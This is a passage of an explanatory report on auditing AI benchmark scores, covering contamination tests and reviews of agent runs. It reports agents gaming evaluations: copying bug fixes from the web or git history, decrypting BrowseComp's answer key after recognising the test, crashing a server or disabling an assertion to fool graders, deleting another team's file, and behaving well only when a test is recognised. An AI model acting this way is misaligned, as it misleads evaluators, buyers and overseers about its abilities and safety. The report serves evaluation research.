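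Oren and colleagues checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The block version detected every set they had included at least ten times. For each of these, a clean model would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing so strong a result. The block version missed all three sets they had included only once. In further trials, the limit of reliable detection was about four copies.

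They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread copying. The most suspicious result was Mistral on ARC, a school science test, with a p-value of 0.001. Even that was borderline, because about 30 tests can be expected to produce an occasional low value by chance.

The order test gives stronger evidence than most other methods because it limits the rate of false accusations. But it works only if the questions were published in random order, and Oren and colleagues suspect that those in at least 14 of MMLU's component tests weren't. It also detects only copies that keep the questions together and in order, so it would miss the reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data. The test also requires token probabilities, which many companies don't provide through their APIs. Benchmark makers could help future auditors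 by shuffling their questions before publication and stating that they did.

### Looking for memories in the answers

Someone who can see only a model's outputs can give the model the start of a test question and ask for the rest. A long, exact continuation is good evidence that the model has seen the text. But failure to continue is weak evidence that it hasn't, because models can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and later training often discourages recitation. In the comparison by Lau and colleagues, such a test had an AUC of 0.732.

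One proposed test is more sensitive. The auditor asks the model to predict a word from a document twice, first normally and then after showing it passages from three similar documents. The extra passages tend to improve the prediction if the document is new to the model and worsen it if the model has memorised the document. In one example, the extra passages corrected ten predictions and spoiled one in a patent from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen. In a patent from its training data, they corrected two and spoiled 11.

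Only about 10% of words react, so the method concentrates on words that the document shares with the added passages. Testing 16 words twice in each of 100 documents takes 3,200 requests, which an outside researcher can afford. The method's AUC was 0.952, almost as high as that of CoDeC, which uses the same idea but needs probabilities.

That figure comes from older open models and from whole datasets. All the unseen datasets were also newer than the models' training data, so changes in writing over time could explain some of the difference. Lau and colleagues reply that newer writing wouldn't explain why helpful passages made predictions worse. A bigger worry, reported by two of the same researchers, is that CoDeC failed to separate seen from unseen parts of the same dataset. A positive result may mean only that the model knows this kind of material, perhaps from practice questions it was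 allowed to use. Lau and colleagues describe their audits of commercial models as mainly exploratory.

A benchmark's owner can prepare for such tests before publication. *DyePack* describes a method in which the owner adds marked questions to the test file and ties each marker to an answer chosen at random. A model that trained on the file will tend to give those answers when it sees the markers. With five markers and four possible answers for each, a model that had never seen the file would match all five by luck about once in 1,024 tries. The owner can therefore calculate the risk of a false accusation and needs only the model's answers. However, nobody can add markers to a test that is already public, and a rewritten copy used for training might not contain them.

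### OpenAI's memory probe

Before it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested for contamination with much more persistent questioning. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI chose these three to exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and acknowledged that the three probably differed in ability.

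GPT-5 received the task's identification number, its description, the programmers' fix and the hidden tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model should not have known. It could change the instructions and the question, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strong cases. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples that the company published.

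All three models recalled details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of the description, which concerned a needless database query when a username was missing. It produced the exact condition in the fix, `if username is None or password is None`. A programmer could guess the first half from the hint, but the hint did not mention a password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function that a fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word along with the code below it.
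- Gemini 3 Flash received only the name of the benchmark and a task number. It described the fault, which let usernames end with a line break, and reproduced the old and new code, with the line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most convincing because the question contained almost no clues. The Claude example is weaker because Claude could have learned the lines it quoted without seeing the fix or the benchmark. The fix only deleted code, and those lines had been in the project's public files before the deletion.

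OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the Django software, and decided to add it. Memory could have added roughly 6.2 percentage points at most on these 31 tasks, out of 500 in the test, since GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by lucky guesses.

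The probe shows that the models knew some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks received each grade. It also did not report running the probe on tasks written after the models were trained, which would have shown how often GPT-5 could get a model to produce a convincing "memory" of a task it had never seen. OpenAI's results on SWE-bench Pro are a partial substitute. The same procedure found fewer and weaker cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix, which suggests that the judges were not simply grading everything as strong.

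### Changing the questions

An auditor can also change the questions and see whether the score falls. One way is to keep the facts and the answer but reword the question. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, did this for 200 questions from the school maths test GSM8K and 200 from ARC, with two new versions of each. For each question they calculated:

gap = result on the published wording − average result on the new wordings

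A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A positive average means the model does better on the wording it might have seen.

Rewording can also make a question harder. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2026 study by Xiao and Cheng in which models that had not trained on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions. Opoku and Banahene therefore wrote 100 new control questions, kept them private, reworded them in the same way and measured how far scores fell. If scores fall by 8 points on the published questions and 5 on the control questions, only about 3 points of the drop need another explanation.

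Opoku and Banahene found no clear sign of contamination in five open models. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the audit. In simulations with 200 GSM8K questions, the basic comparison detected a 10-point advantage 95% of the time and a 5-point advantage 56% of the time. With 100 questions or fewer, it had almost no chance of detecting either. Before making an accusation, they also required the gap to exceed what the control questions could explain. This protects developers from false accusations but lets most contaminated models through. With 60 control questions, an audit of 200 GSM8K questions flagged a 10-point advantage only 5% of the time, and using 200 control questions raised that only to 13%.

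Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions under two conditions. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passed the full question to a second copy, which answered it. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant text. The answering copy saw only the combined result. Song and colleagues reasoned that damaged questions should not raise scores unless the fragments prompted the model to recall something from its training.

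With eight noisy copies, 10 of the 12 models did better than in the clean condition. One model gained 26 points in its best noisy setting. So the scores depend on how the question reaches the model, but contamination is only one possible reason. Eight copies that each rework a question may also do some of the reasoning, and together they may preserve more of the question than a single copy does. Comparing them with eight clean copies would help separate these effects, as would testing the models on questions that none of them could have seen. Song and colleagues also counted any improvement, however small. With one noisy copy, five of the 12 models improved, which is about what chance would produce.

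Changing the names and numbers in a question is a better way to find out whether a model depends on familiar patterns. Angulo and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models did well on new word problems but often failed after researchers altered the numbers or added an irrelevant remark. They recommend choosing the changes before anyone sees the scores, so that an auditor cannot keep trying different changes until one lowers the score.

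Researchers can also write a new test of the same kind. In 2024, a team wrote GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. According to Opoku and Banahene, some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others showed almost no difference. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because a memorised answer to an old problem doesn't help with a new one.

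A cheaper alternative is to sort existing questions by date. If a model does much better on programming problems from before its training data ended than on later ones, it may have seen the earlier solutions. The auditor needs to know when the training data ended, including the data for any later updates, and must check that the newer problems aren't simply harder. The supply of later questions also shrinks with each new model, because its training data ends later. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that tests of this kind need continuous maintenance.

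### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 public questions correctly, and 72% of 200 new questions that writers have tried to match in subject and difficulty. The gap is 8 points. Its standard error is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 200) = 0.036, or 3.6 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated gap, from about 1 to 15 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be too small to matter or large enough to change which model a buyer chooses.

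Even if contamination explains the whole 8-point gap, the leak may be modest. Suppose the model would have scored 72% on the public questions without the leak, and now gets every leaked question right. Each leaked question then adds 0.28 of a correct answer on average, so a leak of about 29% of the public questions (8 ÷ 28) would produce the gap.

Several things other than contamination could produce the same gap. The new questions may be harder, or may contain more mistakes because fewer people have checked them. The grader may reject correct answers to the new questions because it was designed for the old format. The model may also have been trained heavily on questions similar to the public ones without seeing the public ones themselves. An auditor can check the difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to a model whose training ended before the public test appeared. If that older model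 also scores 5 points lower on the new questions, most of the 8-point gap is due to something other than contamination.

An auditor who tests many models is more likely to find a large gap by chance. A clean model would show a gap this large in favour of the public questions about 1.4% of the time. If the results are independent, an auditor who tests 20 clean models has about a one in four chance of finding at least one such gap.

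Adding new questions would narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set. The table assumes that the two scores stay the same.

| New questions | Margin of error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±7.1 points | 0.9 to 15.1 |
| 500 | ±5.3 points | 2.7 to 13.3 |
| 1,000 | ±4.5 points | 3.5 to 12.5 |
| 2,000 | ±4.0 points | 4.0 to 12.0 |
| Unlimited | ±3.5 points | 4.5 to 11.5 |

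Increasing the number of new questions from 200 to 500 is probably worth the money, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the margin by only half a point, because the 500 public questions have their own uncertainty. Rewording the public questions gives a smaller margin for the same number of questions, since the auditor compares each question with another version of itself. Opoku and Banahene got margins of 3.5 to 5.8 points from 200 GSM8K questions. However, rewording can hide much of the contamination.

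### What a clean result can miss

Opoku and Banahene measured the effect of contamination by training four small open models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions and leaving out another 100. Compared with the questions left out, the models improved by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on reworded versions they had never seen.

An auditor who compares scores on the two wordings sees only the difference, about 6 points, and misses the other 19. By this estimate, the comparison misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. The figure can exceed 100% because a model can gain more on the new wording than on the leaked one. One of the four models gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the new versions, so an auditor would have seen a gap in the wrong direction and found nothing suspicious.

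The problem was even worse on ARC. A leak raised one model's score by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 on the reworded ones. The reworded questions kept the original answer options, so the model could still recognise the correct one. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options as well, the model still had a 24-point advantage on the leaked questions.

These were small models with deliberate, concentrated leaks, so the share that rewording hides may differ in a large commercial model. But any model that has learned an answer can still use it if the rewording keeps that answer. Opoku and Banahene also cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who tried 20 ways to update a benchmark. None of those that preserved the meaning gave a significant improvement across all the benchmarks tested. A good result on new questions with new answers is much better evidence that a score is uncontaminated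 than a good result on reworded questions.

Later training can also hide contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning weakened common detection methods, in some cases to the point of being little better than guessing, while most of the inflated score remained. By contrast, Lau and colleagues' method worked at least as well as before on four of five models after later training on example answers or people's preferences. On the fifth, its AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.859.

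The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues leaked questions with worked answers in post-training, while Lau and colleagues looked for text from pre-training and did not test the effect of reinforcement learning. Most leading models now go through a lot of reinforcement learning, so the discouraging result is probably more relevant to them. An auditor would learn more from a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning, but only the developer can provide one.

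Contamination can also come from reinforcement learning, if a developer uses the test's questions in it. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that methods based on token probabilities don't suit this case, because the model has learned to earn rewards, not to reproduce text. The paper proposes a new detection method and a set of deliberately contaminated models for testing it. Such methods don't yet have a long record, so an outsider who finds nothing has little reason to rule out this kind of contamination.

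### What a positive result leaves open

Evidence that a model has seen a test does not show that its score is inflated. For example, Opoku and Banahene found that Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, was slightly more confident on ARC's published wording but no more accurate. The difference in confidence could be chance, since it was the only one of ten comparisons that stood out. Buyers care about accuracy, so an auditor who finds signs of exposure should still measure the effect on the score.

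A positive result also does not show who put the test into the training data, or whether they meant to. The developer may have collected a stray copy from the web, bought data that included the test from a supplier, or trained on text written by another company's model that had been exposed to the test. In the MiniMax case, even a much larger trial with altered questions would not have shown whether the company had collected the test questions from its own servers.

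If a model does much worse on new questions than on the original ones, a buyer can reasonably stop relying on the old score, whatever the cause. Accusing the developer of cheating, however, requires evidence about what people at the company did.

Anyone who publishes a contamination test should give enough detail for others to judge it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording which test material the auditor looked for, what access the method assumed, which data they used to calibrate it, how they examined false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. No single method covers every kind of contamination, so an auditor with enough access should combine several.

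| Method | Access needed | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Training data | The data contain the question or much of its wording | No near-exact copy in the data searched | The developer, an auditor with access, or anyone if the data are public |
| Semantic matching | Training data | The data contain similar text, which someone must then read | No close paraphrase above the chosen threshold | As for overlap search, with more computing |
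| Dataset inference | Token probabilities and a similar unseen set | The model finds the test more familiar than the unseen set | Little, especially for a small test | Researchers with open weights or a suitable API |
| Order test | Token probabilities and a randomly ordered test | The model trained on the file in its published order | Several ordered copies are unlikely; one copy or a rewording is possible | Researchers with open weights or a suitable API |
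| Completion or memory probe | Outputs | The model knows details that the question did not reveal | Very little, because models can use what they cannot recite | Anyone with an API and the answers |
| Added-passage test (Lau and colleagues) | Outputs | The model is familiar with this kind of material | Weak evidence that the whole dataset is new to the model | Anyone who can afford a few thousand requests |
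| Planted markers | Outputs, and control of the test before release | The model trained on the marked file, with a known risk of error | The model probably did not train on that file; other copies are possible | The benchmark's owner |
| Reworded questions | Outputs and control questions | The published wording gives an advantage | No large advantage from the wording itself; knowledge of the answers is possible | Anyone with an API and at least a few hundred questions |
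| Damaged questions (Song and colleagues) | Outputs | The score depends on how the question reaches the model | Little, without a test that is known to be clean | Anyone with an API |
| New questions of the same kind | Outputs | The public score overstates performance on new questions, if difficulty matches | Good evidence that the score holds for similar unseen questions | Anyone who can pay expert writers |
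| Questions dated after training | Outputs and a reliable end date for the training data | The model may have seen the older answers, if difficulty matches | Good evidence against a large effect, if there are enough recent questions | Anyone, if the developer gives the date |

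## Checking the run behind the score

A model that wasn't trained on a test can still find the answers while taking it. It can also fool the grader, or the evaluator can run the test five times and report only the best result. Searching the training data reveals none of these problems, so a checker has to examine what the model did during the run, which outside computers it contacted and how the evaluator counted each attempt.

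### Answers found during the test

Agents in coding tests usually have a command line and often an internet connection, because programmers have both. If the task is a real bug that somebody fixed years ago, the agent may be able to find the fix. In June 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, measured how often agents did this on SWE-bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw each task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed.

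In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's git history. This record of code changes came with the test environment and included changes made after the bug report. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the attempts that passed.

Cursor then repeated the test with both routes closed. It replaced the history with a single entry and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

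The model's score fell only 14 points in the sealed run, although it had copied 63% of its earlier successes, probably because it could have solved most of those tasks by itself. Its score of 87.1% on 731 tasks was about 637 passes, of which about 401 used a retrieved fix. In the sealed run it passed about 534 tasks, 103 fewer, so it could probably have solved around 300 of the 401 without copying. The sealed score also fits OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Pro, which put the most tasks a model could pass honestly at 551 to 561.

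Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, but probably only a small part, because the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions. Agents also tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor's copies of the test environments were made before a repair that removed later changes from the history. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

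Closing the routes also changed comparisons between models. Jain gives results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on a related test, SWE-bench Multilingual, including these:

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% |
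| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access but by 6 in the sealed runs, so more than half of the apparent progress disappears. Composer 2.5 falls from ninth place to last in the sealed runs.

Another company, Datacurve, had found the problem in May. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each read the stored fix in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs that Datacurve reviewed. This could be consistent with Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 barely benefited, because the two companies may have used different instructions, and a model gains nothing by copying a fix it could have written anyway.

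Copying also distorts cost estimates. Vaughan (2026) points out in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that an agent can copy a patch with three commands, while writing one takes many rounds of editing and testing. A company that budgets from the benchmark will therefore set aside too little money. Vaughan also cites a gap of 21.48 points between the ordinary and anti-cheating scores of another model, GLM-5.2.

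### When the test needs the internet

An evaluator can't cut off internet access in a test of web research. BrowseComp, for example, asks agents to find obscure facts online. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's answers to BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, it found 11 that came from material about the benchmark, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. In most of these cases, the answers had leaked into sources such as papers and blog posts. In two, the model worked out that it was probably taking a test and identified which one.

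The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model got the answers to a benchmark it was being tested on. The model went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions. It then identified the test as BrowseComp, whose makers had encrypted the answers but left the method and the password in public code. The model wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

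Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got eight right, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a separate run with a single agent, Anthropic found three more cases and marked them wrong without a rerun. If it had also marked the original 11 wrong, the first run's score would have been about 85.9%. Either correction is too small to matter to a buyer, but the two runs show that encryption gives little protection when the password is public.

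### Fooling the grader

In late 2025, CAISI, as NIST's AI standards centre was then called, searched its old test logs for cheating. It found that agents had retrieved some answers. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 solved three puzzles and o3 solved one with the help of solutions posted online. In other cases, agents had passed the automated grading without doing the task.

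In one benchmark, agents must attack a server through a particular security flaw, and the grader checks whether the attack had its effect, such as making the server stop responding. GPT-4o ignored the flaw and sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with code that would be no use to the project. In one task, a bug was triggering an assertion, a line that halts a program when something is wrong. The model disabled the assertion and left the bug in place.

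Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. These counts don't measure how often models cheat, because CAISI used logs it had collected for other purposes, with different numbers of attempts per model, and its software may have missed cases. The models are also old, and Cursor's results suggest that the problem has grown since.

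NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no stated rule. This makes sense for measurement, because crashing a server is poor evidence of hacking skill whether or not the model understood the task. However, the model's understanding matters for safety. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models that had exploited the scoring code could say, when asked, that users would not want this.

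Asking a model not to cheat may not help. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extreme risks from AI, reports a reward-hacking rate of 80% with one original prompt in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The rate was 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase could be due to chance if there were few runs, but the request clearly did not solve the problem.

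Clear rules are still worth writing because an evaluator can enforce them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* compares old and new instructions for the server test. The old instructions told agents to use only the information provided, which ruled out reasonable steps such as downloading the software's code to study it. The new ones allow that, forbid looking up the attack itself, and warn agents that they will fail if they bring down the server another way.

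### Transcripts, network logs and sealed reruns

The transcript is the best place to start, but nobody can read thousands of long ones closely. CAISI therefore used AI reviewers and had them flag too much at first, such as every internet search. People then checked the flags and refined the criteria. The reviewers did better when they could compare the agent's solution with the intended one, and CAISI combined the verdicts of several models to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes.

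Evaluators should keep looking for loopholes after they find one. The AI developer Poolside removed the git history from its test environments after a model used it to find answers. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, using the git history was the shallowest of several layers of cheating, and changes to the benchmark alone could not prevent the deepest.

A network log records the connections that the test computer made. It can reveal a download made by a program that the agent wrote, even when the transcript shows only that the program ran. But the log often gives only the name of the site. A connection to GitHub could mean that the agent installed a tool or that it copied the answer, so the checker needs the transcript as well.

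Rerunning a test without internet access measures how much that access raised the score. NIST mentions a similar experiment by Scale AI, in which blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. But removing access can also make a test unrealistic. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites. Full internet access may be the right condition for testing what a real attacker could do with the model, because attackers have it.

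Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether better engineering would let the agent solve more tasks. Better tools might fix the problem when an agent stops mid-command or can't open a file.

Published transcripts let other people check a run. When users discovered that agents were reading fixes in SWE-bench's git history, they could search the leaderboard's published logs for the affected results. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it.

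| Problem | Evidence that exposes it | What can remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found online | Transcript, network log, sealed rerun | Whether the model could have solved the task unaided |
| Answer left in files or code history | Transcript, inspection of the test environment | Whether other copies remain |
| Fooled grader | Transcript, final result, extra hidden tests | Whether the reviewers recognised every trick |
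| Harness effect | Rerun with another harness | Which harness best matches the intended use |
| Best of several runs | Full list of runs, with dates and settings | Whether the list is complete |
| Recognition of the test | The model's written reasoning, more realistic tests | Whether the model recognised the test without writing so |

### What an audit of leaderboards could establish

An open route to the answers does not prove that an agent used it. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) treated access and use as separate questions when they examined nine test setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers coding, science, web navigation and customer service. For each setup, they asked whether answers could have entered training data, whether the agent could retrieve them during the test, and whether the harness had leaked them. They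 did not judge any of these 27 routes (three per setup) to be closed.

That result partly reflects a strict rule. Yang and colleagues called a route closed only if they had complete evidence, and treated missing records as unknown. Retrieval was open in seven setups and partly open in two, but they could not confirm that any agent had used it. The leaderboard's records show 29 visits to copies of a benchmark called GAIA, but the agent that made them was not the one in the audit, so they left the matter unresolved. They did confirm harness leaks, in which test material gets into the prompts, the examples or the grader's inputs, in four setups, three of them in current versions.

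The researchers also tested whether two models did better on SWE-bench Verified than on similar repairs from the same projects. GPT-4.1 named a correct file to change in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 23 points, so chance could explain the difference. A second experiment looked for signs that the models could reproduce the published fixes, but its scoring program caught only one of the five answers that human reviewers judged to be reproductions. The study therefore did not establish whether the models had been trained on the benchmark, how common contamination is, or whether it had raised any score.

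Deciding whether a leak had occurred also depended heavily on judgement. The two researchers who reviewed the evidence agreed on only four of the nine setups before they discussed their differences. Someone who reviews a run alone will probably get some of these decisions wrong.

### Repeated and discarded runs

Readers can't tell from the published run's transcripts whether there were other runs. Reporting only the best run inflates a score in the same way as choosing among private variants did on LMArena. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the best of five runs will score about 75% on average, even if every transcript is genuine.

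Discarding individual attempts has a similar effect. An evaluator may have good reason to repeat an attempt after the harness crashes, but if staff look for crashes only among the failures, they give the model a second chance at tasks it got wrong and never remove a lucky success. To detect this, a checker needs a list of every run and every discarded attempt, with the reason for each discard. A company's usage records can help show whether the list is complete, because they also contain the requests from unreported runs, but most outsiders will never see those records.

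### One set of runs, several scores

Even when everyone agrees about what happened in a run, the score can depend heavily on how they count it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

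The values differ so much because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Say a model completes 52% of eight-hour tasks, and its success rate drops by 5 percentage points each time the length doubles. Its success rate falls to 50% at about 10.6 hours. If counting cheated runs as successes adds 15 points at every length, the rate falls to 50% at about 84 hours, which makes the time horizon eight times as long.

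None of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly right. The highest includes credit for work the model did not do. The lowest is right only if the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly, and Cursor's sealed run suggests that this can be far from true. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% if Cursor had counted every copied fix as a failure, but it scored 73% when it could not copy. METR did not consider its June figures robust, and had already warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

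Changing the harness can produce a similar gap without cheating. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the text available to the model as it works. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

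The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare companies' models because the standard harness is the same for everyone. Astra's higher score of 99.9% could be a better guide for customers who will use OpenAI's features, and it could matter more for safety because it is closer to the most the model can do. But a chart that puts it beside a rival's score from the standard harness would mix differences between the models with differences in the software around them.

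### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Some evaluators now directly measure agents' tendency to cheat. In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. It defines the reward hacking rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

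The tracker covers 20 models on this benchmark. The two highest rates below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The lower four come from that article and Gray Swan's page.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
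| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is probably due to a few runs, but the difference between 1% and 50% is far too large to explain that way. The two Google models also show that a developer's name is a poor guide to a particular model's behaviour.

Nobody can use these rates to correct a score on another test. Deleting a colleague's file is a different kind of cheating from copying a bug fix, and a model may do only one of them. For instance, Cursor found fairly small gaps for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on its coding tests, but cheating greatly changed METR's result for the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

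iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has other ties to developers. It built 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, and its change log lists a "Meta credit" on the reward-hacking benchmark without explaining what Meta contributed. Nvidia's models were among the worst for reward hacking, so that partnership doesn't seem to have bought a flattering result. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so outsiders have to trust its judgement about what counts as cheating.

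### When a model recognises the test

A reassuring safety result depends on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness undermines this, and small details can reveal that a task is a test. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 but could not, because its computer had a newer version of the program. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

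Recognising the test led to cheating in that case, but in a safety test it could lead a model to behave unusually well. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The rate in testing would be 0.5%, and 100 tests would have about a 61% chance of finding no harmful behaviour. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be less than 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate, which is a tenth of the real rate.

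Deliberate underperformance causes the same trouble for tests of dangerous abilities. A model that can't answer a question about weapons and one that withholds the answer may produce identical text. For a reassuring result, an evaluator with only the model's outputs has no reliable way to tell them apart. This is why evaluators ask for deeper access:

- With the model's full written reasoning, they can look for remarks about being tested. Silence proves little, since a model may recognise a test without writing so.
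- With access to the model's internal activity, they can look for signs of recognition that never reach the text, although researchers are still working out how to interpret these signals.
- With a version that rarely refuses, they can separate refusal from inability.
- With permission to train a copy on a few correct answers, they can see whether its score jumps. A large jump after very little training suggests that the ability was already there.

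Developers can do all of this themselves, and some report on part of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covers evaluation awareness. But a developer would find it awkward to report just before a launch that its model behaves well only when it recognises a test, so outsiders have good reason to want the same access.

### Reviewing a run

Someone with the logs and enough computing can review a run in seven steps:

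1. List every run of the test, including abandoned and repeated ones, and find out which of them produced the published score.
2. Write down what the agent could reach, including websites, code history, answer files and the grading program.
3. Have AI reviewers flag suspicious transcripts, then have people read those and a random sample of the rest. If the result is reassuring, read the failures too, and look for time limits, broken tools, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test.
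4. Compare the transcripts with the network log.
5. Repeat the test in a sealed environment. If the task needs the web, block the known leaks and repeat the affected questions.
6. Calculate the score under each reasonable rule for cheating, having chosen the rules before seeing the results.
7. Report the scores with the harness, the rules and the number of attempts that each rule affected.

If the scores from step 6 are close, as with Anthropic's 86.81% and 86.57% on BrowseComp, one corrected number is enough. If the remaining scores would lead to different decisions and the evidence does not show which is right, the evaluator should publish the whole range. For example, a company's rules might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them if its time horizon were 71 hours, but not if it were 11.3 hours. The company should then use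 the safeguards until a cleaner test shows that the model does not need them.

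## Who should check which part of a result

The developer usually holds the logs and training data that a full check needs, but it also has the most to gain from a convenient result. Most arguments over who should check AI test results are about this conflict.

### What each party can see, gain and compel

| Party | What it can see | What it gains from the result | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
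| Developer's test team | Training data, weights, transcripts and usage records, but not another organisation's secret questions | A high score helps sales; a low score on a danger test avoids delay | Little: it can repeat a test but usually cannot stop a release |
| Internal audit | In principle, everything the company holds | Its staff work for the company, though their pay need not depend on a launch | Records and interviews, if the board backs it |
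| Benchmark owner | Secret questions, answer key, grader, and transcripts of the runs it carries out | Attention when companies use its benchmark, and sometimes their money | Conditions for a place on its leaderboard |
| Third-party evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | A good relationship may bring more access and work | Nothing beyond its contract |
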